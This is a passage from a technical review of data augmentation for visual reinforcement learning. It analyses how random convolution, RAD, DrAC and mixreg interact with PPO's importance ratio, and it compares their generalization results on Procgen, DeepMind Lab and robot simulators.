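| Probability on original image (old policy) | Probability on altered image (current policy) | Ratio | Gradient if the action was good | Gradient if the action was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | normal | normal |
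| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | one fifth of normal | zero |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | zero | five times normal |

The result is particularly unhelpful in the middle row, where the convolution has made the agent much less likely to take a good action. Training should correct this mistake, but the correction has only a fifth of its normal strength.

A program could instead compute the old probability on the altered image too. The ratio then starts at 1, but the agent chose its action from the original image, so the ratio no longer corrects for how the data arose. Raileanu and colleagues reject both versions as unsound. Their objection to the mixed ratio is too strong in one respect. Without clipping, its average over the actions the old policy would take is

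$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(o))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}\,A(o,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid f(o))\,A(o,a)$$

which is the expected advantage of a policy that acts on the altered image. This is a different objective from PPO's, but a perfectly reasonable one for an agent that should play well in any colours. The trouble comes from the clip, which distorts this average, and from very large ratios, which make it noisy.

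### Keeping altered images out of PPO's objective

Raileanu and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method, DrAC. The agent plays on original images and PPO's objective uses original images, so the ratio is the standard one. The altered images appear only in two added terms:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - 0.1\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(o))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(o) - V(f(o))\big)^2$$

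KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero only when p and q agree. The first term penalizes differences between the policy's action probabilities on the two images, and the second penalizes differences between the value function's predicted returns. Gradients pass only through the network's outputs for the altered image, so training moves those outputs toward the ones for the original.

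In the example above, suppose that jumping and standing still are the only actions and that the current policy still gives each a probability of 0.5 on the original image. On the altered image the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so the divergence is about 0.51. A gradient step to reduce it raises the network's score for jumping in proportion to the difference in probability, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The size of this correction does not depend on whether the jump turned out well, and clipping does not remove it. DrAC therefore corrects the mismatch most strongly in the cases where RAD may learn least.

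| Method | Image used for playing | Image used in PPO's objective | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Altered | Altered, with the same kernel | Distance between features |
| RAD | Original | Altered | None |
| DrAC | Original | Original | Differences in policy and value |

Raileanu and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 from six values between 0.0001 and 1. They use it for both terms because, they argue, the Adam optimizer rescales the gradient of each loss separately. But Adam rescales the total gradient of each parameter, so in the layers that their policy and value function share, which make up most of the network, the balance between the two terms still depends on their relative sizes.

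*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* classes RAD as implicit regularization because it changes the data without adding a penalty. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024) compared this approach mathematically with explicit penalties like DrAC's. They found that altered inputs alone push the policy toward consistency only once the critic, the network that estimates returns, gives the same estimates for original and altered images. Even then, the implied penalty is a divergence with the two policies in the opposite order from DrAC's. They recommend DrAC's order because the reverse also rewards random behaviour and made training less stable in their experiments. Their derivation is for soft actor-critic and similar algorithms and does not depend on the importance ratio, so it is a separate argument for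 explicit penalties.

### Does the ratio explain the failures?

To test their argument, Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on three Procgen games: Chaser, a maze game with pursuing enemies; Miner, a digging game; and StarPilot, a shooter. They applied greyscale and random convolution to each, once with RAD and once with DrAC. On new levels, DrAC did at least as well as plain PPO, while RAD did much worse. The researchers attribute the difference to RAD's incorrect ratio.

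The experiment shows that the placement matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the ratio, because DrAC also lets PPO learn from the original images, while RAD replaces them with altered ones. Rand-FM also uses altered images, but its ratio does start at 1. In the same paper, it scored 1.4 on new Chaser levels, compared with 5.0 for PPO, and 8.8 on StarPilot, compared with 24.7. A correct ratio is therefore not enough to make random convolution work in these games, and some of RAD's losses may come from the convolved images themselves. The choice of transformation also matters. When Raileanu and colleagues used the best transformation for each game, often random crops, RAD came close to DrAC, averaging 131 against 138 on a scale where PPO scores 100.

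Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared RAD and DrAC on seven Procgen games whose training levels all had the same background. With random convolution, RAD reached 98% of PPO's score on the training levels and 108% on new backgrounds, while DrAC reached only 88% on the training levels but 186% on new backgrounds. RAD did not collapse, but it gained very little from the convolution. Ko and Ok describe RAD as giving PPO both original and altered observations. If so, PPO could have learned normally from the original ones, while the clip and the small ratios kept it from learning much from the altered ones. That would fit the scores, although Ko and Ok did not measure the ratios.

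DrAC's lower training score points to a different problem, which Ko and Ok call interference. Training the network for consistency can conflict with training it to earn the game's rewards. They therefore postpone the perturbation until PPO has finished, then freeze a copy of the network and train the original to reproduce the copy's responses to clean images, on those images and on altered versions. This stage has no PPO objective, so it has no importance ratio. It took half a million steps at the end of a run of about 25 million, kept 98% of PPO's training score and raised the score on new backgrounds to 211%. They also found that early gains can fade. In Heist, agents that received altered images only during the first fifth of training stopped improving on test levels as soon as the altered images stopped.

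The clearest failure occurred with much larger models. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, used PPO to improve two vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models acted on clean images, but the updates used images that were each blended equally with a random photograph. One model, π0.5, solved 78.8% of its training tasks before PPO and 93.2% after ordinary PPO, but only 0.8% after PPO with blended images for both the policy and the critic. The other, GR00T N1.5, solved 95.4% after ordinary PPO and 0.2% after PPO with blended images. In the π0.5 runs, the share of clipped samples rose whenever the policy received blended images.

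Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that the policy produces too many bad actions on blended images and that PPO then clips too many updates. The mismatched ratio would explain the clipping, and the mismatch should be far more severe for a robot than for a video game agent. A Procgen agent chooses among 15 actions, but a robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, and Grooten and Vanschoren compute one ratio for five successive movements. If blending shifted the intended movement by one standard deviation in each of 20 such numbers, a typical ratio would be about e^−10, or one in 22,000.

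Training worked when only the critic received blended images, which leaves the importance ratio unchanged. The models solved 98.0% and 97.4% of the training tasks. On visually altered test tasks, π0.5 improved from 73.9% to 81.7%, while GR00T N1.5 stayed at 66.0%. Grooten and Vanschoren ran each setting once and did not try random convolution, but a collapse in both models is unlikely to be due to chance. Their advice to alter only the critic's images seems to conflict with DrAC's results, where the policy term alone helped more on new Procgen levels than the value term alone (127 against 115, with PPO at 100). However, DrAC's policy term is outside the importance ratio, and Grooten and Vanschoren did not test such a term in any of the four placements they compared.

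### Learning the kernel instead of drawing it

Raileanu and colleagues also tested Meta-DrAC, a variant that learns the kernel instead of drawing it at random. The kernel is a single 3 × 3 convolution whose weights change during training. At each step, Meta-DrAC uses 90% of the collected experience to update the agent with DrAC and the current kernel. It then evaluates the updated agent on the remaining 10% and adjusts the kernel in the direction that would have made the update more successful. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another.

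Learning the convolution kernel brought almost no benefit. Averaged over the 16 Procgen games, Meta-DrAC scored 101.2 on new levels, with PPO at 100, while a simpler variant that chose among eight ready-made transformations scored 139.7. Random convolution was the best of the eight in two games, CoinRun and Jumper. DrAC with random kernels scored 8.8 in CoinRun and 6.6 in Jumper, compared with 8.6 and 5.8 for Meta-DrAC and 8.5 and 5.8 for plain PPO. The differences in CoinRun are within the spread between runs, but in Jumper the learned kernel had none of the random kernels' advantage over PPO. Raileanu and colleagues nevertheless say that the learned kernel does reasonably well in the games where random convolution helps.

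Meta-DrAC's method of evaluating kernels probably explains this. It tests them on a held-out 10% of experience, which also comes from the training levels, so a kernel gets no credit for preparing the agent for unfamiliar colours. The identity kernel, which makes both consistency terms zero and turns DrAC back into PPO, would do well on this test, and Meta-DrAC's scores roughly matched PPO's. A learned kernel also provides only one recolouring at a time and changes gradually, whereas random draws give the agent unrelated recolourings throughout training. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, from 2026, still uses random kernels, altering each training batch with either a random convolution or a blended photograph, with equal probability.

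## Tests on colours and textures never seen in training

Random convolution should help most when a test changes a game's artwork but not the game itself. Lee and colleagues ran such tests in CoinRun, in a 3D maze and with a simulated robot arm, and agents trained with Rand-FM kept far more of their skill than those trained with the other methods. The study also compared Rand-FM with training on extra rendered styles. This comparison comes close to measuring effective diversity directly, but it used too few runs and styles to give a firm answer.

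### New artwork in CoinRun

In the smallest test, agents trained for 100 million steps on one CoinRun level with a blue desert background. Lee and colleagues then tested them on the same level with 26 other backgrounds, including grassland, a seabed and several pictures of space. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | Training background (% solved) | New backgrounds (% solved) | Standard deviation, new backgrounds |
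|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100 | 34.6 | 4.5 |
| Dropout (randomly switches off parts of the network) | 100 | 25.3 | 12.0 |
| Greyscale | 100 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| Inverted colours | 95.0 | 37.5 | 0.8 |
| Cutout with coloured boxes | 100 | 41.9 | 5.5 |
| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 | 1.4 |
| Random convolution alone | 95.0 | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| Rand-FM | 100 | 78.1 | 3.5 |

All the methods learned the training level, but only those with a random convolution solved more than half of the test episodes. Greyscale had done fairly well on the dogs and cats, but here it did no better than plain PPO, probably because the backgrounds differ in texture and brightness as well as colour. Colour jitter was the best of the simpler methods. Lee and colleagues' version varies only brightness, contrast and saturation, so a blue desert stays blue. A jitter that also changed the hue might have done better.

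Random convolution's success is a little surprising, because this test changed the background but not the character or obstacles, and a single kernel generally cannot produce that combination. Evidently the agents did not need to see such a change beforehand, as long as training had stopped them from relying on the colours of one desert.

Lee and colleagues also built a version of the level with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid. Rand-FM again did much better than PPO on new backgrounds. However, as Lee and colleagues point out, the agent could tell the coins apart by location because the layout never changed. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent trained with random convolutions can learn a rule about colour.

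The larger test, with 500 training levels and half of the themes withheld, is harder because the character, floor and moving obstacles change along with the background, and the layouts are also new. Rand-FM solved 99.6% of its training levels but 58.7% of the 1,000 test levels, compared with 39.8% of the test levels for cutout.

New layouts may account for roughly half of that gap. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, with the same number of training levels and familiar artwork, plain PPO lost about 20 points on new layouts. The remaining 20 or so would then come from the new artwork. This division is rough because the two experiments had different set-ups. Cobbe and colleagues' figures cannot be used to convert 58.7% into a number of training levels, because their agent had already seen the artwork used in the test. Under those conditions, PPO scored 66.6% after training on only 100 levels.

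Laskin and colleagues repeated the large test with RAD. Random convolution, colour jitter and cutout with coloured boxes all helped more on the withheld themes than random cropping did. Their colour jitter does change the hue, which may be why it compared well. They published the results only as learning curves, and the replication is not independent because Kimin Lee is an author of both papers. The results still show that random convolution can help on new artwork without the feature matching loss and despite RAD's mismatched importance ratio. On ordinary Procgen levels, where the artwork is familiar, cropping often does better than random convolution.

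### A maze and a robot arm

In DeepMind Lab, the agent sees a small 3D maze in first person and has 90 seconds to collect a goal object as often as it can. Each collection earns ten points and moves the object to a random place. Lee and colleagues trained agents with one style of wall and floor, then tested them in the same layout on 36 new combinations of six walls and six floors.

Plain PPO scored about 353 points in the style it had trained on and 55 in the new ones, a fall from about 35 goals to five or six. Rand-FM scored 368 and 358, so it had almost no generalization gap. Its gap on the large CoinRun test was 41 points, probably because that test also changes the layout and the shapes of the sprites, while the maze test changes only the surfaces.

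The third task comes from Surreal, a framework for training simulated robots. A robot arm earns reward for lifting a block that starts at a random place on a table. Besides the image, the agent receives the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, which don't depend on colours or textures. Lee and colleagues trained the agent with one table and block and tested it in five environments with different tables, floors and blocks. Rand-FM scored 357 in these tests, compared with 59 for plain PPO.

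For both tasks, they also trained plain PPO with domain randomization, which gave it many rendered styles instead of one:

| Task | PPO, one style | PPO, many styles | Rand-FM, one style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 styles) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Block lifting | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 styles) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

The introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper lists 55.4 as the maze score for cutout, but their results table lists it as the score for plain PPO. The table is more likely to be right, since it compares that score with the score of the same algorithm trained on 16 styles. For block lifting, cutout's score in the introduction is 31.3, lower than plain PPO's 59.2 in the table.

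### How many rendered styles is a random convolution worth?

At face value, training on one style with random convolutions worked better than training on 16 rendered styles in the maze or 25 in block lifting. These results support a narrower claim than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that their method is more effective than simply increasing the number of training environments.

One reason is the spread between runs. If the two methods were equally good, differences this large would turn up by chance about one time in eight for the maze and one in six for the robot (by Welch's t-test, with three runs of each method). Both results favour the same method, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but neither is convincing alone. Rand-FM's advantage over PPO with a single style is much clearer. In block lifting, the domain randomization runs, which used 25 styles, must also have differed greatly.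 Evenly spaced scores with their average and spread would be 13, 169 and 325, so domain randomization may have worked about as well as Rand-FM in one run and failed in another.

The rendered styles were also few and simple. The 16 maze styles combine only four walls with four floors, and the 25 robot styles combine five table colours with five block colours. Rand-FM, however, trains on thousands of recolourings over a long run. Because the experiment compares a little rendered variety with far more artificial variety, it cannot show which kind is better in equal amounts.

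Other work suggests that increasing the number of styles well beyond 25 would still help. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, trained simulated robots to copy demonstrations and drew the training and test textures from separate sets of 81 images. As they increased the number of training environments from 5 to 100, the largest drop in success rate from any one kind of change shrank from 40 percentage points to less than 10. Tobin and colleagues' object detector needed about 1,000 textures to stay accurate. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a simulator for two-armed robots, has a library of 11,000 textures.

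In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), detailed, varied textures were much more effective than ones generated by a simple procedure for training a network to locate a cube in real images. Plain table and block colours are therefore a weak form of domain randomization.

The findings of Lee and colleagues are still useful to an experimenter who has only a handful of rendered styles or no access to the renderer, since random convolutions can help at least as much as those few styles would. But they measured effective diversity only in surfaces. The maze layout was the same in training and testing, and the block-lifting task never changed, so neither result shows how many extra layouts a random convolution can replace.

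### A comparison by another group

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SECANT*, provide the closest thing to an independent replication. They combined Lee and colleagues' random convolution with soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO, and compared it with domain randomization in Robosuite, another robot simulator. The four tasks were opening a door, fitting a nut onto a peg, lifting a pot with two arms and putting a peg in a hole. Apart from domain randomization, the agents trained with a clean background and plain objects. The tests had new textures on the table, floor and objects, with ten variations at each of three levels of difficulty. These are the rewards averaged over the four tasks, with five runs of each method:

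| Test textures | Plain SAC | Domain randomization | Random convolution | SECANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59 | 92 | 283 | 662 |
| Hard | 62 | 81 | 169 | 589 |
| Extreme | 51 | 62 | 135 | 336 |

Random convolution outscored domain randomization in ten of the twelve combinations of task and difficulty. Both exceptions were in two-arm lifting, where neither method reached the 100 points that Fan and colleagues treat as the minimum for solving a task. This result agrees with Lee and colleagues' and extends it to another algorithm, but it shares a weakness with theirs. Fan and colleagues deliberately made the range of randomized training styles narrower than the range of test styles, to imitate real use, and a wider training range might have changed which method scored higher.

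Their own method, SECANT, did much better than either. It first trains an expert with random crops, then trains a second network to copy the expert's actions from heavily altered images. The alterations include random convolutions, coloured boxes and blends with photographs. Part of the improvement may come from the photographs, but the order of training also matters. When Fan and colleagues applied the same heavy alterations in a single stage of reinforcement learning, the agents did worse even in the environment they trained in. Ko and Ok's results in Procgen also favoured postponing the perturbation until the agent had learned the task.

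Fan and colleagues tried two more realistic kinds of visual change. In a driving simulator, agents trained at noon in clear weather, then drove in rain or at sunset. Averaged over five such conditions, cars trained with random convolution went 357 metres without a collision, compared with 199 for domain randomization and 116 for plain SAC. Some of that gain comes from better driving in general, since the random-convolution cars covered 648 metres in clear weather and plain SAC covered 282. In the other test, agents trained to find a lamp in one furnished room, then searched 20 new ones. Random convolution raised the success rate from 14% to 39% in the easier rooms and from 9% to 34% in the harder ones, though these rooms also differed in layout and furniture.

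### Evidence from inside the network

If random convolutions teach an agent to ignore artwork, its network should produce similar features for the same situation drawn in different styles. Lee and colleagues measured this in the small CoinRun test by matching frames across styles, a measure called cycle-consistency. Rand-FM scored 67.8% and plain PPO scored 18.9%, which supports the idea.

A stricter, three-way version of the test used two episodes in new styles. A frame counts only if matching it through both episodes, in either order, leads back to where it started. Plain PPO scored 4.4%, colour jitter 15.6% and Rand-FM 43.3%. Even with Rand-FM, more than half of the frames failed, so the features are far from fully independent of the artwork.

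Fan and colleagues used the same measure on 15 frames from each episode. Random matches would pass the two-way test, by landing within one frame of the starting point, about 19% of the time, and would pass the three-way test about 4% of the time. On the nut and pot tasks, plain SAC scored 24% and 20% in the two-way test, hardly better than chance. Random convolution doubled these scores to 48% and 40%. In the three-way test it brought no improvement, scoring 9% and 7% compared with 16% and 7% for plain SAC, with spreads about as large as the scores.

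The pot task also shows that consistent features across styles help only if the policy has learned how to act on them. Random convolution doubled the two-way score there, but the agent failed to lift the pot at any level of difficulty.

Lee and colleagues looked at attention as well, using Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image influenced the network's decision. They scaled each map so that its values σ sum to 1 and calculated its entropy:

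$$H = -\sum_{h,w} \sigma_{h,w} \log \sigma_{h,w}$$

The entropy is low when a few places dominate the map and high when influence is spread out. Moving from the training background to new ones raised it from 2.77 to 3.54 for plain PPO, but only from 2.28 to 2.44 for Rand-FM. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to influence spread evenly over 16 and 34 cells of the map for PPO, and over about 10 and 11 for Rand-FM.

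Entropy measures only how concentrated a map is, so a map focused on one irrelevant cloud would have very low entropy. Lee and colleagues' example images show Rand-FM responding to obstacles and coins, but they are a small selection. The success rates are better evidence that the agent attends to the relevant parts of the image.

### Later tests on robots

New textures are still difficult for robots. Xie and colleagues also tested a real robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pick up objects from a cabinet top. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials in familiar surroundings and 88.9% when patterned paper covered the wall behind the cabinet, but only 52.8% when the same kind of paper covered the cabinet top. The training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables, which probably explains much of the difference.

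That robot had already trained with random crops and with random colour changes, noise and missing patches. Both sets of alterations improved its performance on new table textures. Xie and colleagues found the effect of cropping surprising, because cropping shifts an image without changing its textures. In the large CoinRun test, by contrast, cropping helped less than colour changes. Cropping may prevent a network from tying an action to particular pixels, which would help with many kinds of change, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

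Training on one kind of visual change can also help with another. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, a 2025 paper on robot policies, reports reasonable performance when the type of visual randomization differs between training and testing, but only limited success when the table height changes. This fits the maze results, in which training on recolourings that looked nothing like the test walls still helped.

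In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, simulated robots reached for a target, pushed an object or put a peg in a box. The paper's method, SCPL, trains on original and altered images and adds losses that keep the agent's value estimates and actions consistent. Its average score was 83 in the training environment, 74 with new background colours and desktop textures, and 65 when complex pictures covered the desktop. Plain SAC scored −12 even in training, so its poor test scores are weak evidence about how well it generalizes. SCPL also uses several other losses, so it is hard to attribute its result to any one perturbation.

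Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, also used Robosuite, to test agents that plan ahead using a learned model of their surroundings. For such agents, one misread image can make a whole sequence of predictions wrong. They trained these agents on clean scenes and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, running each method ten times. VIGOR's average score was 132, compared with 40 for the planning method it builds on and 92 for the best competitor. The middle half of VIGOR's scores averaged 59, so a minority of high scores raised the overall average.

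VIGOR shifts every training image slightly and blends half of them with unrelated photographs. It averaged 238 on two of the Robosuite tasks, compared with 149 when every image was only blended and 113 when every image was only shifted. In three tasks from another simulator, Park and colleagues replaced the photographs with random convolutions. The agent still performed well on new visuals, though not as well as with photographs. They conclude that consistent predictions, rather than the choice of perturbation, make the agent robust. That holds for the choice between strong perturbations, but the low score with shifts alone shows that VIGOR still needs one.

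## Blending observations and targets from different levels

An average of two frames from different levels, unlike a recoloured frame, may have no single right action. Wang and colleagues' method, mixreg, therefore averages the training targets along with the images. Numerical targets such as advantages are easy to average, but discrete actions such as "jump" and "move right" can't be averaged.

### Mixup for image classifiers

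Mixreg adapts a technique from image classification. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained classifiers on weighted averages of two labelled pictures:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The mixing coefficient λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If λ is 0.7, a picture of a cat blended with a picture of a dog gets a label of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The classifier therefore learns to shift its prediction gradually as one picture fades into the other. On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2%.

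Zhang and colleagues also tried blending the pictures but keeping only the label of the more heavily weighted one. This gave an error of 5.2%, no better than ordinary training with its best settings, so nearly all of the improvement depended on blending the labels.

### The rules for PPO

Mixreg does not change how the agent plays. The agent acts on original frames, and PPO estimates advantages and value targets from real sequences of play. The blending happens just before each update. The program pairs every stored step i with a random step j from the same batch, draws a separate λ for each pair, and takes weighted averages, with weight λ on step i and 1 − λ on step j. It averages the observations (the blended image is õ), the advantages, the value targets, and the probabilities that the old policy gave to the two actions:

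$$\tilde{p}_{\text{old}} = \lambda\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_j \mid o_j)$$

Procgen's actions are separate buttons, so the program takes the action ã from the heavier frame: a_i if λ is at least 0.5, and a_j otherwise. PPO then maximizes its usual clipped objective with the blended advantage and the ratio

$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde{a} \mid \tilde{o})}{\tilde{p}_{\text{old}}}$$

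The value function learns to predict the blended value target from the blended image. Wang and colleagues' value loss also limits how far a prediction may move from the old prediction, so they blend the old predictions too. PPO's entropy bonus uses the policy's action probabilities on the blended image.

Wang and colleagues describe mixreg as mixing observations from different levels, but the procedure doesn't check which levels the two frames come from. This hardly matters with their settings. They ran 256 copies of the game on 500 training levels, so if the agent spends about equal time on each level, at most about one pair in 100 comes from a single level. With ten training levels, at least one pair in ten would come from a single level, and with one level, as in the smallest CoinRun test, every pair would.

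### Most blends are faint

The program draws λ from a beta distribution, Beta(α, α), which is symmetric around 0.5. With α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α shrinks, λ is more likely to fall near 0 or 1, where the blend is almost entirely one frame. Wang and colleagues use α = 0.2, which is in the range that Zhang and colleagues found to work well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

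At this setting, the smaller of the two frame weights is below 0.1 in about 67% of draws and below 0.01 in about 42%. A weight below 0.01 changes no pixel by more than three steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Both weights are at least 0.3 in only about 13% of draws. A typical mixreg image is therefore an ordinary frame with another level faintly overlaid, and a large minority are practically unaltered. These nearly clean images serve much the same purpose as the identity kernel in Rand-FM, although they are far more common.

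The heavier frame has an average weight of 0.90, so its blend, averaged over all possible partners, is 90% the frame itself and 10% the average frame of the batch. Its targets shrink toward the batch average in the same proportion. Individual blends vary randomly around this average. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves more generally that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on modified inputs and targets with zero-mean random perturbations added to both.

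### One pair of frames

Suppose that in frame i the agent jumped. The old policy gave jumping a probability of 0.8, the advantage was +2 and the value target is 6. In frame j, from another level, the agent moved right, with a probability of 0.4, an advantage of −1 and a value target of 2. The blended targets depend on λ as follows:

| λ | Action | Blended old probability | Blended advantage | Blended value target |
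|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frame i alone) | jump | 0.80 | +2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | jump | 0.68 | +1.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | right | 0.56 | +0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | right | 0.48 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0 (frame j alone) | right | 0.40 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

In the row for λ = 0.4, the agent moved right only in frame j, where doing so was worse than average, but a successful jump in a different level makes the blended advantage positive. PPO therefore makes moving right more likely on the blended image. For this pair the blended advantage is 3λ − 1, so its sign is wrong whenever λ lies between 1/3 and 1/2, which happens in about 5% of draws.

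A closer copy of mixup would keep both actions. The policy term for the blended image would then be

$$\lambda A_i \log \pi(a_i \mid \tilde{o}) + (1-\lambda) A_j \log \pi(a_j \mid \tilde{o})$$

At λ = 0.4, this encourages jumping with a weight of 0.8 and discourages moving right with a weight of 0.6, so each action gets credit or blame only for its own result. Mixreg's rule resembles the variant of mixup that kept only the label of the image with the larger weight and lost nearly all of the benefit. The comparison is rough, because that experiment used α = 1, which produces many more blends close to half and half, and because mixreg still blends the advantage and the value target.

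The misplaced credit is also less harmful than it looks. At λ = 0.4, frame i adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the blended advantage, and it would have added the same amount whatever the agent did in frame j. In policy-gradient theory, a bonus that does not depend on the action changes no probabilities on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This is also why an algorithm may subtract the predicted value from the return to get an advantage. The argument holds only approximately for mixreg, since the agent chose its action from the clean frame j, not the blend. But it suggests that the partner's advantage mostly adds noise rather than consistently favoring bad actions. Over all draws in which frame j has the larger weight, the average blended advantage for moving right is about −0.7, which is weaker than the true −1 but has the correct sign.

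### Is the ratio still an importance ratio?

Mixreg's ratio is not strictly an importance ratio, which has the probability of the same action given the same image in its numerator and denominator. Mixreg's denominator blends old probabilities for different actions and images. At λ = 0.7, for example, it adds 70% of the probability of jumping in one level to 30% of the probability of moving right in another.

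One might defend it by saying that mixreg wants the policy to change in proportion as one image fades into another, and that the blended probability is simply the value such a policy would have. This is true only if both frames have the same action. Suppose the old policy moved right with a probability of 0.1 in frame i. At λ = 0.4, a policy that changes in exact proportion would move right with a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. Mixreg divides by 0.56, so the ratio starts at 0.5 instead of 1. A consistent denominator would use the same action in both terms:

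$$\lambda\, \pi_{\text{old}}(\tilde{a} \mid o_i) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{old}}(\tilde{a} \mid o_j)$$

This is a valid probability, corresponding to an agent that picks one of the two frames at random, with chances λ and 1 − λ, and acts on that frame. To compute it, the program would have to store the probabilities of all 15 actions at each step instead of only the probability of the action the agent took.

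A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper wrote that the ratio's denominator should be the old policy's probability of the action given the observation. If that means the blended observation, the ratio would start at exactly 1, as it does in Rand-FM. Raileanu and colleagues would object to that too, because a game defines rewards and transitions only for real observations. The objection seems a little pedantic for a recoloured frame, since the saws and the coin are where they were. It is stronger against a blend, because no state of the game looks like two levels at once and nobody can say what jumping there would lead to.

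The median weight of the lighter frame is only about 0.024, so in half of all draws the blended old probability used as the denominator is within 0.024 of the correct value, the heavier frame's own probability. This error is negligible for common actions but not for rare ones. Suppose the agent took an action with a probability of 0.02 in the heavier frame, and the lighter frame's action had a probability of 0.9. With a weight of 0.024 on the lighter frame, the denominator roughly doubles, to 0.041. If the network gives the blend the same action probabilities as the heavier frame, the ratio starts at about 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, it starts at about 0.19. A rare action that turned out well then gets half or a fifth of its normal reinforcement, and one that turned out badly gets no correction because clipping removes the gradient.

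The error is smaller in the other direction. If the network's output for a blend matches its output for the heavier frame, the starting ratio is at most 1 divided by that frame's weight, and so cannot exceed 2. RAD's ratio has no such limit. Mixreg's ratio is unsound, but the error is therefore fairly mild and mainly slows learning from unusual actions. Mixreg still outscored plain PPO on Procgen, so the flaw evidently does not prevent the method from helping, though a corrected ratio might do better.

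### The version for Rainbow

Wang and colleagues also apply mixreg to Rainbow, an algorithm that learns values instead of a policy. Its network estimates Q(o, a), the expected return from taking action a after observing o, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Rainbow doesn't use a ratio of policies, so the problem with PPO's denominator does not arise.

The rule is easiest to follow for the deep Q-network (DQN), the simpler algorithm that Rainbow extends. DQN trains Q(o, a) toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next observation o′. Mixreg trains Q(õ, ã) toward

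$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[\lambda Q(o'_i, a') + (1-\lambda) Q(o'_j, a')\big]$$

The network evaluates the two next frames separately, and the program blends the results, so it never needs a blended next frame.

The target takes the maximum after blending the values, so it uses the same action for both levels. Suppose jumping is worth 10 and moving right is worth 4 after frame i, while jumping is worth 0 and moving right is worth 5 after frame j. At λ = 0.7, the blended values are 7.0 for jumping and 4.3 for moving right, so the target uses 7.0. Blending the best value from each level would give 8.5. Taking the maximum after blending can only lower the target, and the difference is small when one level has little weight in the blend.

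Rainbow predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns instead of a single average, and it adds up three rewards before using the network to estimate the rest of the return. Mixreg blends these probabilities and rewards. It takes the best next action from the frame with the larger weight in the blend and uses that action for both frames.

Rainbow's version also takes the discount from the heavier frame, which causes errors when only one of the two levels has ended. Rainbow marks the end of a level by setting the discount to zero, which excludes any later reward from the target. If only the lighter frame's level has ended, the target still includes a share of the network's prediction of future reward, although that level can give no more. The target omits the lighter frame's predicted future reward if only the heavier frame's level has ended. PPO's version avoids both errors because it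 computes returns from real play before blending.

The mismatch between action and result remains in Rainbow. If λ is 0.4 in the earlier pair, the network learns a target for moving right that includes 40% of the reward for a jump.

### Why continuous actions are easier to blend

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint. The average of two torques is another torque, so the program can blend actions in the same proportion as everything else, instead of taking the action from the frame with the larger weight. It can therefore blend a complete transition (the state, action, reward and next state). The states in this research are also lists of numbers, such as positions and velocities, rather than images.

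Blending can produce a bad action. If one driver steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average of their actions steers into the tree. The blended next state may also be physically wrong. Gravity's turning effect on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of the pendulum's angle, so it is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down or balances exactly upright. An even blend of those two cases gives a horizontal pendulum with no turning effect, although the effect is actually greatest there. The error is much smaller when the blended angles are close. For example, blending 10° and 20° gives a sine of 0.258 for 15°, and the true value is 0.259.

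The general rule comes from calculus. If f gives the next state for each combination x of state and action, and M is a limit on how sharply f curves, then

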